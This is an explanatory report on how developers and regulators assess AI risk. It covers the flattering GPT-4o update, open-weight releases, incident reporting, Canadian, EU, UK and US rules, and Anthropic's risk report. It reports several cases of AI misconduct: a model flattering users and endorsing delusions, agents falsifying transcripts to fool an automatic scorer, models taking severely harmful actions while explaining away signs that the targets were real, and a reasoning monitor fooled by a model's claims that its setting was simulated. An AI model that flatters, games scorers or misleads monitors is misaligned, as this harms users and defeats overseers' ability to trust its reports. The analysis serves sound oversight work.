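OpenAI had already released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The next one combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model too eager to please.

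Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the danger of excessive agreement but had no release test for it. They went with the model's good quantitative results over the testers' impressions.

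OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) describes reports of it supporting delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

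The A/B test failed because people often like answers that agree with them, so a flattering model can get better ratings while giving worse advice. The company had also used thumbs-up ratings in training, so it was judging the model partly by the same measure that had probably helped cause the problem. A larger trial would have reduced random error without removing this bias.

A propensity test might have caught the flattery before release, and OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It was harder to know in advance how much the flattery would matter. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Flattery can do more damage in personal advice than in an opinion on a poem, and a developer can learn about a shift in use like this only by studying how people use the product.

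OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the company's number of weekly users as 500 million. That figure indicates how many people the update could have reached, but not how many received harmful advice or acted on it. Someone who made a bad decision that week may never have connected it with a software update.

### No second chance after releasing the weights

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because ChatGPT ran on its servers. A developer cannot do this once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone can copy them and run the model on other computers. The Marketing AI Institute made this point about the GPT-4o episode, quoting a warning that nobody can roll back an open model in the same way.

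A developer that has released a model's weights can stop distributing a faulty version, warn people and publish a better one, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Suppose a developer forecasts that a medical chatbot will cause 0.1 serious injuries a month, but the true figure is 1. If the chatbot runs on the developer's servers and is withdrawn after three months, it will have caused about three injuries instead of the forecast 0.3. If people have the weights, the injuries may continue for years, and the developer may not discover its mistake because it can't see the conversations.

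A forecast for an open release also has to cover changes other people will make later. They can retrain the model, remove its refusals or connect it to better tools. A developer could offer the model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. This would help the developer find ordinary errors while it could still correct them. It would learn much less from the trial about what happens after someone removes the safeguards.

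Open release also has safety benefits. Hugging Face's staff used their own open models to investigate the attack on their systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that safety requires giving defenders broad access to AI. This is a good reason to release some models openly, but the decision still can't be reversed. The case for keeping control of the weights until there is better evidence is therefore stronger when the forecast is less certain.

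### What monitoring and incident reports miss

Data from real use can replace some of the weakest guesses in a risk estimate. A company may learn what people ask, how often they follow the advice, and which groups get the worst answers. Shevlane and colleagues also want developers to turn unexpected behaviour into new tests. Anthropic did this after its models entered outside systems. When it recreated one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

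Some laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these are of little use when nobody has discovered the incident. When Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations in its July report, neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic's own search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. It found that incident in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

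Publication can also be slow. Sabin reports that Irregular notified the affected AI companies in late July, but Google didn't publicly confirm its May incidents until 18 September. An outsider estimating in August how risky such tests are would have counted too few incidents.

Even complete reports can't give a rate of harm without the number of people exposed. Twenty reports of dangerous medical advice would be alarming if 1,000 people had asked for advice, and much less so if 10 million had. The share of harms that people report also matters. If one injured user in ten files a report, 20 reports mean about 200 injuries, but if only one in a hundred does, they mean about 2,000. Reports may also rise without any increase in harm, for example after a newspaper publishes details of where to send them.

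Records kept by the developer avoid some of these problems, though they can be wrong too. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, all on a small scale. The agents did this to fool the test's automatic scorer, but it also made the records less reliable for investigators. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

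The cause of an incident can be harder to establish than what happened. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were part of the exercise. By September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real. It couldn't find a single cause in their training, and its checks before release had not detected any sign of behaviour this serious.

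According to The Decoder, METR advised that a full inquiry into an incident of this kind could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fix addresses it. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and their work did not cover the earlier incidents during training.

Without knowing the cause, assessors can't easily tell whether a later model has reduced the risk. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better in tests because of improved training or because they recognise the test. Improved training should also make the models safer in real use, but if they are only recognising the test, they may be no safer. Anthropic's recreation can't settle the question,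 because the newer models took harmful actions in it only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

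## How do regulators use risk to decide what must be tested?

Thorough testing is too expensive to require for every algorithm, so many regulators first make a rough judgement of risk and use it to decide how much testing, outside review and monitoring an algorithm needs. Canada uses a questionnaire to judge risk, and the EU's AI Act uses a list of products and purposes. EU and British rules for online platforms rely partly on the number of users.

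Someone usually has to make this first judgement early, before anyone has tested the finished system.

### Canada's scoring system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make, or help make, an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a permit. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score.

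| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The algorithm itself accounts for only 9% of the points. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of a recent version, in which officials say whether the effects of a decision are reversible, how long they could last, and how badly the decision could affect a person's rights, health or income. They also say whether the algorithm is hard to explain and whether it keeps learning while in use. None of the risk questions requires officials to report an error rate.

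The score therefore mostly measures severity and reach, and takes little account of likelihood. That is a sensible way to decide how thoroughly to check for errors, since a department may not know the error rate until it has checked. The measure of reach is cruder, because officials give the share of clients the system will apply to, not the number. A system used on all 200 clients of a small programme falls in a higher bracket than one used on a fifth of a programme's five million clients.

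The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of them, it deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies.

Suppose a department scores 90 risk points for a system that recommends whether to approve disability benefits. That is 53% of 169, which makes the system Level III, or "high impact". The department needs at least 62 mitigation points to qualify for the deduction, which would lower the score to 76.5, or 45%, and make the system Level II.

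One mitigation point can therefore change the level of any system with a raw score between about 87 and 99. The department could get the deduction without consulting anyone, because the questions on data quality, fairness and privacy alone are worth 67 points. The deduction matters less at the top of the scale, where a system with all 169 risk points would still score 85% and stay at Level IV.

The level determines which checks the department must carry out. The table lists some of them from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

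| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

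Under these rules, with the extra mitigation point in the example, a person would no longer have to make the final decision on each benefit claim, and the head of the department would no longer have to approve the system. The expert review would stay the same.

At every level, departments must set up tests of the data and the model for unintended bias before launch, and they must monitor results afterwards. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened the rules on testing and monitoring and added more detailed questions about algorithms and their effects.

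Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch to check that the answers match the system they built. They must publish the final result and update it when the system's functions or scope change. A department can lower a system's level only through a new assessment, not by putting the required measures in place.

One low-scoring system changed how employment insurance staff organised their work so that they dealt with active claims first. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for it, which put it at Level I under an older version of the scoring. The department therefore needed no expert review and didn't have to tell claimants about the system. Thirty points would also be Level I today, though the questions have changed. The rating is plausible for a tool that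 only reorders work, as long as a claim at the back of the queue doesn't leave somebody without money they are owed.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" if it belongs to one of two groups, rather than by giving it a score. The first group covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a machine or medical device, or is itself such a product, if product law requires an outside assessment. The second covers AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and the triage of emergency patients.

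Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a triage system for emergency departments is on the list, while a general-purpose chatbot that millions of people ask about their symptoms may not be. Legislators made most of the risk estimate in advance, for whole categories of use. This gives companies more certainty than a case-by-case calculation would, but it treats a hiring tool the same whether it is used on ten applicants or ten million.

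A provider can also argue that its system is exempt under Article 6(3), which covers systems on the Annex III list that don't pose a significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption. Software that sorts job applications by date could qualify, but software that ranks applicants by their likely performance could not.

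Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and choose measures to reduce them, in an order the Act sets out. It must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose.

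The Act doesn't set those thresholds, and the provider's choice greatly affects the size of the test. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 20% of qualified younger applicants, and the provider wants to know whether it rejects more of the older ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rejection rate of 30% among older applicants, at the usual 5% significance level, the provider needs about 290 people in each group. If it decides in its risk assessment that a two-point gap would be serious, it has to be able to detect a rate of 22%, which takes about 6,500 people in each group, more than 20 times as many.

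Before selling the system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the Annex III list do this assessment themselves. An outside body must assess biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for that product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that that procedure doesn't automatically require an outside assessment, because some product laws let manufacturers rely on standards instead.

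A "high-risk" label therefore leads to more testing, but often not to independent testing. Canada is stricter about independence. At least one expert reviews every system from Level II upwards, either an outside expert or a government expert who, under the official guidance, shouldn't have worked on the project.

Article 27 requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system, to carry out a second assessment. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what harm it could do them, and who will oversee it. This covers much of what a provider can't know. But a private employer that buys a hiring tool usually has no such duty, even though the tool is high-risk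 and the employer knows far more than the provider about who applies for its jobs.

After sale, the provider must collect data on how the system performs, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The EU said one reason was that technical standards were late. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave practical examples of which systems count as high-risk and which don't. The guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

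### Very large platforms in the EU

A social network's recommendation algorithm can reach more people than almost any system on the AI Act's list. The EU regulates these algorithms mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. When such a service includes AI, the EU assesses the AI first through the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits.

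The user threshold only determines who has to do the assessment. Article 34 requires the platform to examine, at least once a year, the risks from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The platform has to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. The DSA's recitals, which explain its articles, suggest looking at how many people a harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

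Platforms must also do a new assessment before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. In April 2024 TikTok launched the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission opened proceedings, objecting that TikTok hadn't first assessed the risk of addictive behaviour, especially among children. TikTok suspended the programme and in August 2024 made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

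In that case, the regulator didn't have to prove that the rewards had made anyone addicted. A regulator can act on a missing assessment much sooner than it could measure the harm, which is probably the greatest practical advantage of requiring the assessment first.

Article 35 then requires the platform to take measures to reduce the risks it has found, and its list of examples includes testing and adapting algorithms. Testing is therefore one of several responses to a risk, and the platform largely chooses how to test. For example, a platform that finds its recommendations might lead teenagers to videos about extreme dieting could create test accounts, have them watch a few such videos, and count how many more the algorithm recommends. It would have no particular reason to run this test if it hadn't identified the risk.

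The quality of these assessments is therefore crucial, and early reviews found serious weaknesses. The first 19 services completed their assessments in 2023, but most of the public first saw them in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign and research organisations, reviewed them in March 2025. It found that they concentrated on harmful material posted by users and did not adequately cover risks from the platforms' own design, including recommender systems. They also contained too little data for outsiders to judge whether mitigation measures worked.

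In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu, an online marketplace, had a similar problem. It considered Temu's October 2024 assessment inaccurate because it relied on general industry information and not on details of Temu's own marketplace. Commission staff had used a mystery shopping exercise, which showed that customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, such as baby toys and small electronics.

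In Temu's case, a fairly simple test revealed the problem with the risk assessment. Article 37 also requires platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. An auditor who only checks whether the platform followed its own procedure could easily miss such an error, because an orderly procedure can still use the wrong data.

### Risk levels and user numbers in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services of all sizes that let users share content with each other, as well as search engines. Ofcom, the communications regulator, expects each service to assess 17 kinds of priority illegal content, such as terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse material. The service rates the risk from each kind as negligible, low, medium or high, after considering how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

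Illegal material can have a greater impact on a popular service because it can reach more people. Ofcom generally treats a service as large if it has more than seven million monthly users in Britain, and it recommends some measures only for large services. But a small forum may still be rated high risk for grooming if adults can use it to send private messages to children.

This approach can cover small but dangerous services below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. It also requires many more organisations to make the first judgement, including some with no specialist staff.

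A service must carry out a new assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation. For recommender systems, Ofcom's codes of practice also tie testing directly to the risk rating. This applies to services that already test changes to their recommender systems on live users and have a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal content. These services should collect safety measurements during the tests to see whether a change would expose users to more illegal material.

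Suppose a service has seven million users who each see 100 posts a day, and one in 10,000 of the posts they see is illegal. The service tries a new algorithm on 1% of users and compares them with another 1% who keep the old one. The group with the old algorithm sees about 700 illegal posts a day. If the group with the new one sees 840, the difference is probably too large to be chance, assuming the views are roughly independent. Applied to everyone, the new algorithm would produce about 14,000 extra views of illegal posts each day.

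A product team that measured only clicks and viewing time could miss this increase, or even welcome the new algorithm because people spent longer on the app. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it relied on users' approval in its trial of the flattering ChatGPT update. But the safety measurement depends on the service recognising illegal posts, so the count may hardly change if the new algorithm promotes a kind of fraud that moderators usually overlook.

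The measure covers only services that already run live trials, so a high-risk service that changes its algorithm without a trial doesn't have to collect these measurements. This avoids imposing an expensive testing system on small companies, but some of the least careful services may be those that run no trials.

### When the first classification is wrong

Under all these rules, if someone wrongly classifies a dangerous system as low-risk, it may never get the test that would have revealed the danger. The people who classify systems often have a reason to want a low classification, because it saves them time and money.

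Even honest officials can underrate a system's risk if they lack information about it, for example because they bought it from a secretive supplier. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but on risk questions it can make a system look safer than it is. If the department with 90 risk points didn't know the answers that accounted for six of them, its score would be 84, just under 50%, and its system would drop to Level II.

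In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) warns that scores based on self-assessment can mislead, especially when guidance is poor. An official who helps run the Canadian process acknowledged to Kaye that the assessments vary in quality. IT departments often completed the early ones, without the legal or social expertise to judge effects on people's rights.

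Expert review can catch some of these mistakes. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to first check the department's answers and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers can therefore catch a system rated Level II that should be Level IV, but they can't catch the most serious mistake, a dangerous system rated Level I, because Level I systems get no expert review.

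As a safeguard, the EU requires a provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption to document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can request the assessment. The Omnibus kept registration but reduced the information providers must enter. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the decision to keep registration but argued that the shorter entries would make these systems harder to track across countries. Authorities are less likely to request an assessment if the public entry gives them little cause for suspicion.

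Kaye describes how immigration lawyers in Canada used the published assessments to learn about systems that affect their clients. One unusually detailed release revealed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how an automated tool categorised applicants to a youth work programme. Someone who knows the applicants may notice a risk that the department missed, but only if the department discloses enough.

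The best argument for assessing risk first is that testing everything would leave too little money to test each system thoroughly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a regulator can afford either thorough tests on 200 systems or quick tests on all 1,000. The thorough test detects 90% of dangerous systems and the quick one detects 50%. If the risk assessment puts 40 of the dangerous systems among the 200, thorough testing finds 36 of them, whereas quick tests on all 1,000 systems find only 25.

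The result depends on how good the classification is. If it puts only 25 of the 50 dangerous systems among the 200, thorough tests find about 22, fewer than the quick tests would have found. The two approaches break even when the classification puts about 28 of the 50, or 56%, among the 200. Improving the thorough test can't make up for a poor classification, because even a perfect test misses the dangerous systems outside the 200.

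The numbers are invented, and no regulator appears to have published the share of dangerous systems that its first classification misses. A regulator could estimate that share by giving a random sample of low-rated systems the full review. If 5% of low-rated systems deserved a higher rating, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those. Canada's government could have sent every Level I case to an expert instead of sampling, because its departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, according to Kaye.

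A minimum test for every system, such as Canada's bias testing, also limits the damage from a wrong classification. Such a test works best for faults that regulators know to look for, and would do less for a model with abilities its developer didn't expect. Classification by intended use can miss such a model. The OpenAI prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no intended public use to classify. The AI Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their intended use.

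## How do regulators turn test results into a judgement of risk?

For the most capable general-purpose models, regulators mostly leave this judgement to the developer and then review the developer's reasoning. The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a group presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking its safeguards. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article doesn't specify how to turn a test score into a conclusion about risk.

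The EU's method is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

### From a list of risks to a decision

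Under the Code of Practice, every developer must consider four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyber attacks, loss of human control over a model, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to mental health or elections. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

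Suppose one scenario is a novice using the model to make a dangerous virus. The developer first gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as past incidents, expert interviews and studies of what rival models can already do. It has to use this information to design its tests. If the experts think laboratory skill is the main obstacle, a written virology exam won't reveal much about the scenario.

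The developer then tests what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The Code's examples range from sets of questions to uplift studies, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Some testing has to be open-ended to find behaviour nobody thought to look for. The developer also has to show that the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. It can do this partly by documenting how the test differed from real conditions. AISI did something similar for Zero Energy when it disclosed the missing defenders and the badly configured router.

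Up to this point the developer has mostly done a safety assessment. The next step in the Code of Practice is a risk assessment, in which the developer builds a risk model from its scenarios and evidence and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of probabilities together with a range of damage in euros, a cell in a risk matrix, or a single word such as "moderate".

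This makes estimates hard to compare. Two developers could both call an attack "unlikely" when one means one in ten and the other one in a thousand. But requiring developers to give a probability might not help much. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a threshold for biological weapons, so a developer might invent a number.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the developer has to keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. The developer must also add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment, because a new filter, for example, may be easy to defeat or may cover only one of the scenarios.

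Monitoring continues after release. The developer must collect complaints and incident reports, and give enough independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This outside research should help address the limits of tests that the developer designed itself.

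### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Developers decide what risk is acceptable by sorting models into what the Code of Practice calls "systemic risk tiers". For the four risks that every developer must consider, the tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do. Developers may also include estimates of risk in the definition. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the developer describes the necessary safeguards before it needs them.

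The Code's risk tiers are capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to derive such thresholds from a limit on expected harm, but the Code doesn't set one. Developers are expected to explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, so a developer that tolerates more harm can set higher tiers and still follow the procedure.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Suppose a tier begins when novices using the model can complete 30% of a set of laboratory tasks, and novices in the developer's study complete 24%. In earlier studies, better prompting raised results by up to a third. An improvement of a third would bring this model to 32%, so a careful developer would treat the model as already in that tier.

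The size of the margin depends on how well the developer knows its own past mistakes. The Code sensibly mentions the accuracy of earlier assessments as a factor, but a developer can calculate that accuracy only if it recorded its predictions and later checked them. The developer must also forecast when it expects to have a model in a higher tier than any it has now. If it published these forecasts, outsiders could compare them with what happened.

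### When developers have to assess again

A full assessment for every small change would be wasteful, so the Code of Practice combines frequent light tests with occasional full ones.

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| At trigger points during development and use | Lighter tests, which can be automated |
| Before placing the model on the market | Full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office |
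| Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the earlier case for accepting the risk | New full assessment and an updated report |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Updated report, with some exceptions |
| At least every 12 months after a model enters the market | Review of the company's whole framework for managing risk |

The developer chooses what triggers a test. It might test a model each time the computing power used in training doubles, or when it gives the model a new tool or makes the model available to more users. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment or a full one.

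Reassessment depends on the developer noticing an important change, and a shift in behaviour may be harder to notice than a new tool. Under a rule like the Code's, OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that the update that made GPT-4o more flattering didn't undermine its earlier assessment.

The Code is also weak on models that never reach the market. It covers risk during development, but the only fixed deadline for a first full assessment is the market release. A research prototype like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would get the lighter tests, and would get a full assessment only if those tests or an incident led the developer to do one.

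The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally receives the developer's report by the time the model goes on sale, but the Code doesn't require the Office to approve the model before release. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can first send an interim report, which must explain why it considers the risk acceptable, and send the rest up to 15 business days later. Millions of people could therefore be using the model before the Office has seen the detailed test results.

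### The exemption for similarly safe models

A developer can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, called the safe reference model. Under the Code of Practice, the new model must not create materially different ways for harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference, for example in the model's behaviour or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

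If the model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to arrange outside evaluation, give independent researchers the usual access, or publish a summary of its report. These exemptions are reasonable for a smaller version of a model that has already been fully assessed. If the larger model couldn't help a novice make a virus, a version with lower scores on every relevant benchmark probably can't either.

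The exemption protects less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous abilities. Retraining could leave a model's benchmark scores unchanged but make it much more likely to break rules. The condition about other differences is meant to cover this, but it applies only to differences the developer knows about.

The reference model may not have had a full assessment. Any model that went on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well enough and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model can therefore avoid outside evaluation partly because there is a lack of evidence against an old one.

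### What the Commission can enforce

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

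Missing reports and skipped tests should be the easiest failures to prove. If a developer followed the steps, set its own tiers and rated the risk "moderate", it would be harder to show that its judgement was wrong. The Commission would have to argue that the tiers were unreasonable or that the evidence didn't support the rating, and it would need its own experts to do so. The power to test models matters most here, because it would let the Commission look for evidence that the developer missed or left out.

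### Three American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires less than the European Code. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards they use, and how they manage the risk from using models internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

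SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer needs some idea of likelihood to decide whether a risk is "material". But the law doesn't require developers to publish a probability, and it doesn't set a maximum acceptable one.

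*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the state's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may be hurt in the meantime. California therefore lets companies design their own methods, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The disclosures should help legislators write better rules later.

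New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives its main terms. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
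|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Basis for assessment | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework |
| Outside audit | Not required, but developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. Under the European Code, a developer has five days to make a first report after learning that its model has caused a serious cyber breach. For an incident covered by the state laws, it usually has 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

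All three states rely on the developer's own framework rather than on a likelihood estimate in a set format, which can reward vague commitments. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company takes much less legal risk if it promises to "consider" pausing development when a model passes a particular test than if it promises to pause, because regulators can check whether it kept the firmer promise.

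Illinois's audits could reduce the problem if auditors check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions, as well as whether the company followed its framework. They could then find the sort of errors that outside reviewers have already found in Anthropic's reports. An audit that only checks whether the company followed its framework will be easy to pass if the framework is vague.

The state laws may not last in their present form. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would have overridden some of them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would have replaced. Anthropic called the wording imprecise and said it would rewrite it.

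### How good are the frameworks?

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, rated the published frameworks of 12 AI companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

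The researchers scored risk modelling as part of identifying risks, and the median score in that category was 16%. The median for analysing and evaluating risks was 17%, and a company that copied the best answer to every question in that category would have scored only 39%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

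Without a defined tolerance, it is hard to tell whether a safeguard is good enough. The researchers wanted companies to set pairs of thresholds, one for the danger and one for the protection. For instance, a company might decide that if its model can help novices with 30% of a set of laboratory tasks, its filters must block 99% of requests for that help. The company would then need to use a risk model to explain why 99% is enough and 90% isn't.

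Some of the gap is understandable, because nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods and nobody yet knows how to estimate some of the risks from AI. But most companies could have improved a lot just by copying their competitors. A company that adopted the best existing practice on all 65 criteria would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The ratings measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company might model risks carefully but describe the work in one sentence, or make many commitments it doesn't keep. The researchers also scored the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. Some frameworks will have changed in the year since. A finished assessment can show more about actual practice.

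### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts by a developer to turn test results into a judgement of risk. Its 186 pages cover misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic bases its conclusion about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide. Others are that the misalignment it knows about would cause little expected harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

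Some of these claims depend on several others. Anthropic gives four reasons to think it hasn't missed severe, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to make models go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It considers missed misalignment of this kind "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" overall.

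Whether the overall verdict follows depends on how independent the four reasons are. Suppose "unlikely" means one chance in five and "somewhat unlikely" means one in three, and an assessor who had no evidence would start at 50%. In odds, the four reasons multiply the starting odds by 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4:

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64

Odds of 1 to 64 are a probability of about 1.5%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four reasons rest on the same evidence, the assessor should count it only once, and the probability stays at about 20%. These figures are invented, but real reasons could overlap in this way. If models behave well because they recognise tests, both the tests of the current models and the company's experience with earlier ones could be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often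 than it believes.

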